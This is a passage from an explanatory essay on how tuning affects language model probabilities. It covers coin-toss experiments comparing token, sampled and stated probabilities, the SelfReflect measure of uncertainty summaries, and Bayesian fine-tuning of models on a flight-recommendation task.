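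The formula for the ideal tuned model also applies to reasoning. If the reward depends only on the answer, then $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the same for every trace that leads to a given answer. Tuning therefore changes the total probability of each answer, as it did for the blunt and polite replies, but not the relative probabilities of the traces that lead to it. An ideal tuned model would become more likely to give the right answer, but the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rather than luck would stay the same.

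### Token, sampled and stated probabilities

We can get a tuned model's probability for an answer by reading the token probabilities, counting answers over many runs, or asking the model to state a probability. In *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025), these methods gave different results even for a coin toss.

Toney-Wails and Wails gave ten prompts about chance, such as "Flip a coin", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. They ran each prompt five times as written and five times with an added instruction to be fair or random. Both models answered the coin prompt with "heads" all ten times, with a token probability of 0.998 or more. But in separate conversations, both could describe the correct distributions for scenarios like these.

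Asking models to choose at random had inconsistent effects. Asking GPT-4.1 to pick a Shakespeare play uniformly at random lowered the average probability of its choice from 0.66 to 0.20, still far above the 0.026 of an even choice. For a playing card, the same instruction raised the probability of the DeepSeek model's choice from 0.6 to 0.994, and it always picked the seven of hearts.

Token probabilities and samples didn't always match either. For a die roll, the DeepSeek model answered 4 every time, although its average token probabilities were 0.3 without the instruction to be fair and 0.593 with it. If the answers had been independent draws with those probabilities, the chance of ten 4s would have been less than one in 2,000. The researchers used the default decoding settings, which could explain the mismatch.

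A model that gives "heads" a token probability of 1 can't serve as a source of random tosses. That probability doesn't show that the model believes coins always land heads, because the prompt asks it to do something and heads is an acceptable response. Toney-Wails and Wails didn't test untuned versions of the models, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from tuning. Tuning may not cause all of it, since Gupta and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning also favored heads.

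An assistant could also describe its uncertainty in words. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) ask in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether a single piece of text can summarize all the answers a model might give and how likely it is to give each. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might say it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are also possible.

SelfReflect measures how well a summary describes a model's distribution over answers to a question. The model generates 50 answers, then further answers in which one word at a time is hidden. A second language model predicts each hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the two predictions are close for every hidden word, the summary contains the same information about further answers as the 50 answers do, so an ideal summary is a sufficient statistic.

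To check the measure, Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary higher 94% of the time, while a language model acting as a judge did so only 48% of the time. They also found that even advanced reasoning models summarized their own answer distributions poorly by this measure. Sampling several answers first and then summarizing them worked much better. Someone who runs a model many times can therefore estimate its answer distribution even if the model can't describe it in a single run. A good score doesn't mean that the answers are right, since a model split evenly between two wrong answers would score well if its summary described that split.

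Working with probabilities given in a prompt is another skill. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave tuned models a table of how often each combination of outcomes had occurred, then asked for the most common combination, probability estimates or new samples. Llama 3.1 8B found the most common combination 59% of the time when there were 12 combinations and 21% of the time when there were 54. Llama 3.3 70B did so 100% and 97% of the time, respectively.

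The models did worse when they had to count the observations themselves, and performance fell by more than 60% as the prompts grew longer. Performance also changed when the same frequencies were assigned to different labels, even though these were arbitrary letters. These tests measured the models' stated answers, which depend on counting and arithmetic. They don't show what a model's next-token probabilities would be if it continued the list of observations.

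### A distribution over text and beliefs about the world

Even before tuning, a probability for a piece of text isn't a degree of belief in what the text says. Suppose a predictor is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but 30% of the writers in its training data think it is Sydney. The best forecast of the next word gives Sydney a probability of 0.3. If $w$ is the state of the world, the general relation is

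$$P(\text{text says }a)=\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{text says }a\mid w)$$

The same forecast could come from a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.7 to Canberra being the capital and assumes writers never make mistakes. As with the coin histories, one more observation distinguishes the two predictors. After one writer says Sydney, the predictor that assigned Canberra a probability of 1 still gives Sydney a probability of 0.3 for the next independent writer, while the other gives it 1.

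Tuning for correct answers doesn't turn token probabilities into beliefs, either. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in some group, and the answer it favors is right 70% of the time. The pretrained probabilities are 0.7 for that answer and 0.3 for the alternative, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3, so with $\beta=0.2$ tuning multiplies the odds by $e^2$. The ideal tuned model gives its favored answer with probability 0.95, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

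If the model also had to state a probability, a suitable reward could still train it to state 70%. A model's token probability for an answer can therefore differ widely from its stated probability without any error about the world, because the first is how likely the model is to give that answer and the second is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

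Tuning can also aim at Bayesian behavior directly. Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), trained models to imitate an exact Bayesian that recommends flights. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), later examined these models in detail. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to the same user and then learns which flight the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The latent variable is the direction and strength of the user's preference for each feature.

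One version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was trained on the Bayesian's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong because early rounds provide little evidence. Another was trained on the user's true choices. On new conversations, the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, and the other version did so 69% of the time. The model without this extra training did little better than chance, which is one in three.

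Training on users' true choices gave the less Bayesian model, although minimizing log loss on those choices should also lead to Bayesian forecasts, given ample data and successful training. A user's first choice is hard to predict, so the true choices are a noisy signal, while the Bayesian teacher's recommendations always follow from the evidence. The comparison also favors the Bayesian-trained model because it measures agreement with that model's own teacher.

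Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore looked at more than agreement. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Reordering the earlier rounds didn't significantly change either model's accuracy, as one would expect from a Bayesian here. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. However, in conversations where a model's decoded beliefs were more accurate, its recommendations weren't noticeably closer to the Bayesian's.

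When the researchers inserted a particular belief about the user's preferences into the Bayesian-trained model, its recommendations partly shifted, although no single layer or token position accounted for the effect. Transferring beliefs from this model to the one trained on true choices made that model's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than the Bayesian-trained model's. The model trained on true choices also encoded information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations, so its beliefs were only part of the problem. These results are some evidence that tuning can teach a model both to encode a posterior and to act on it, at least in a task with a short list of possible preferences and a fixed rule for how users choose.
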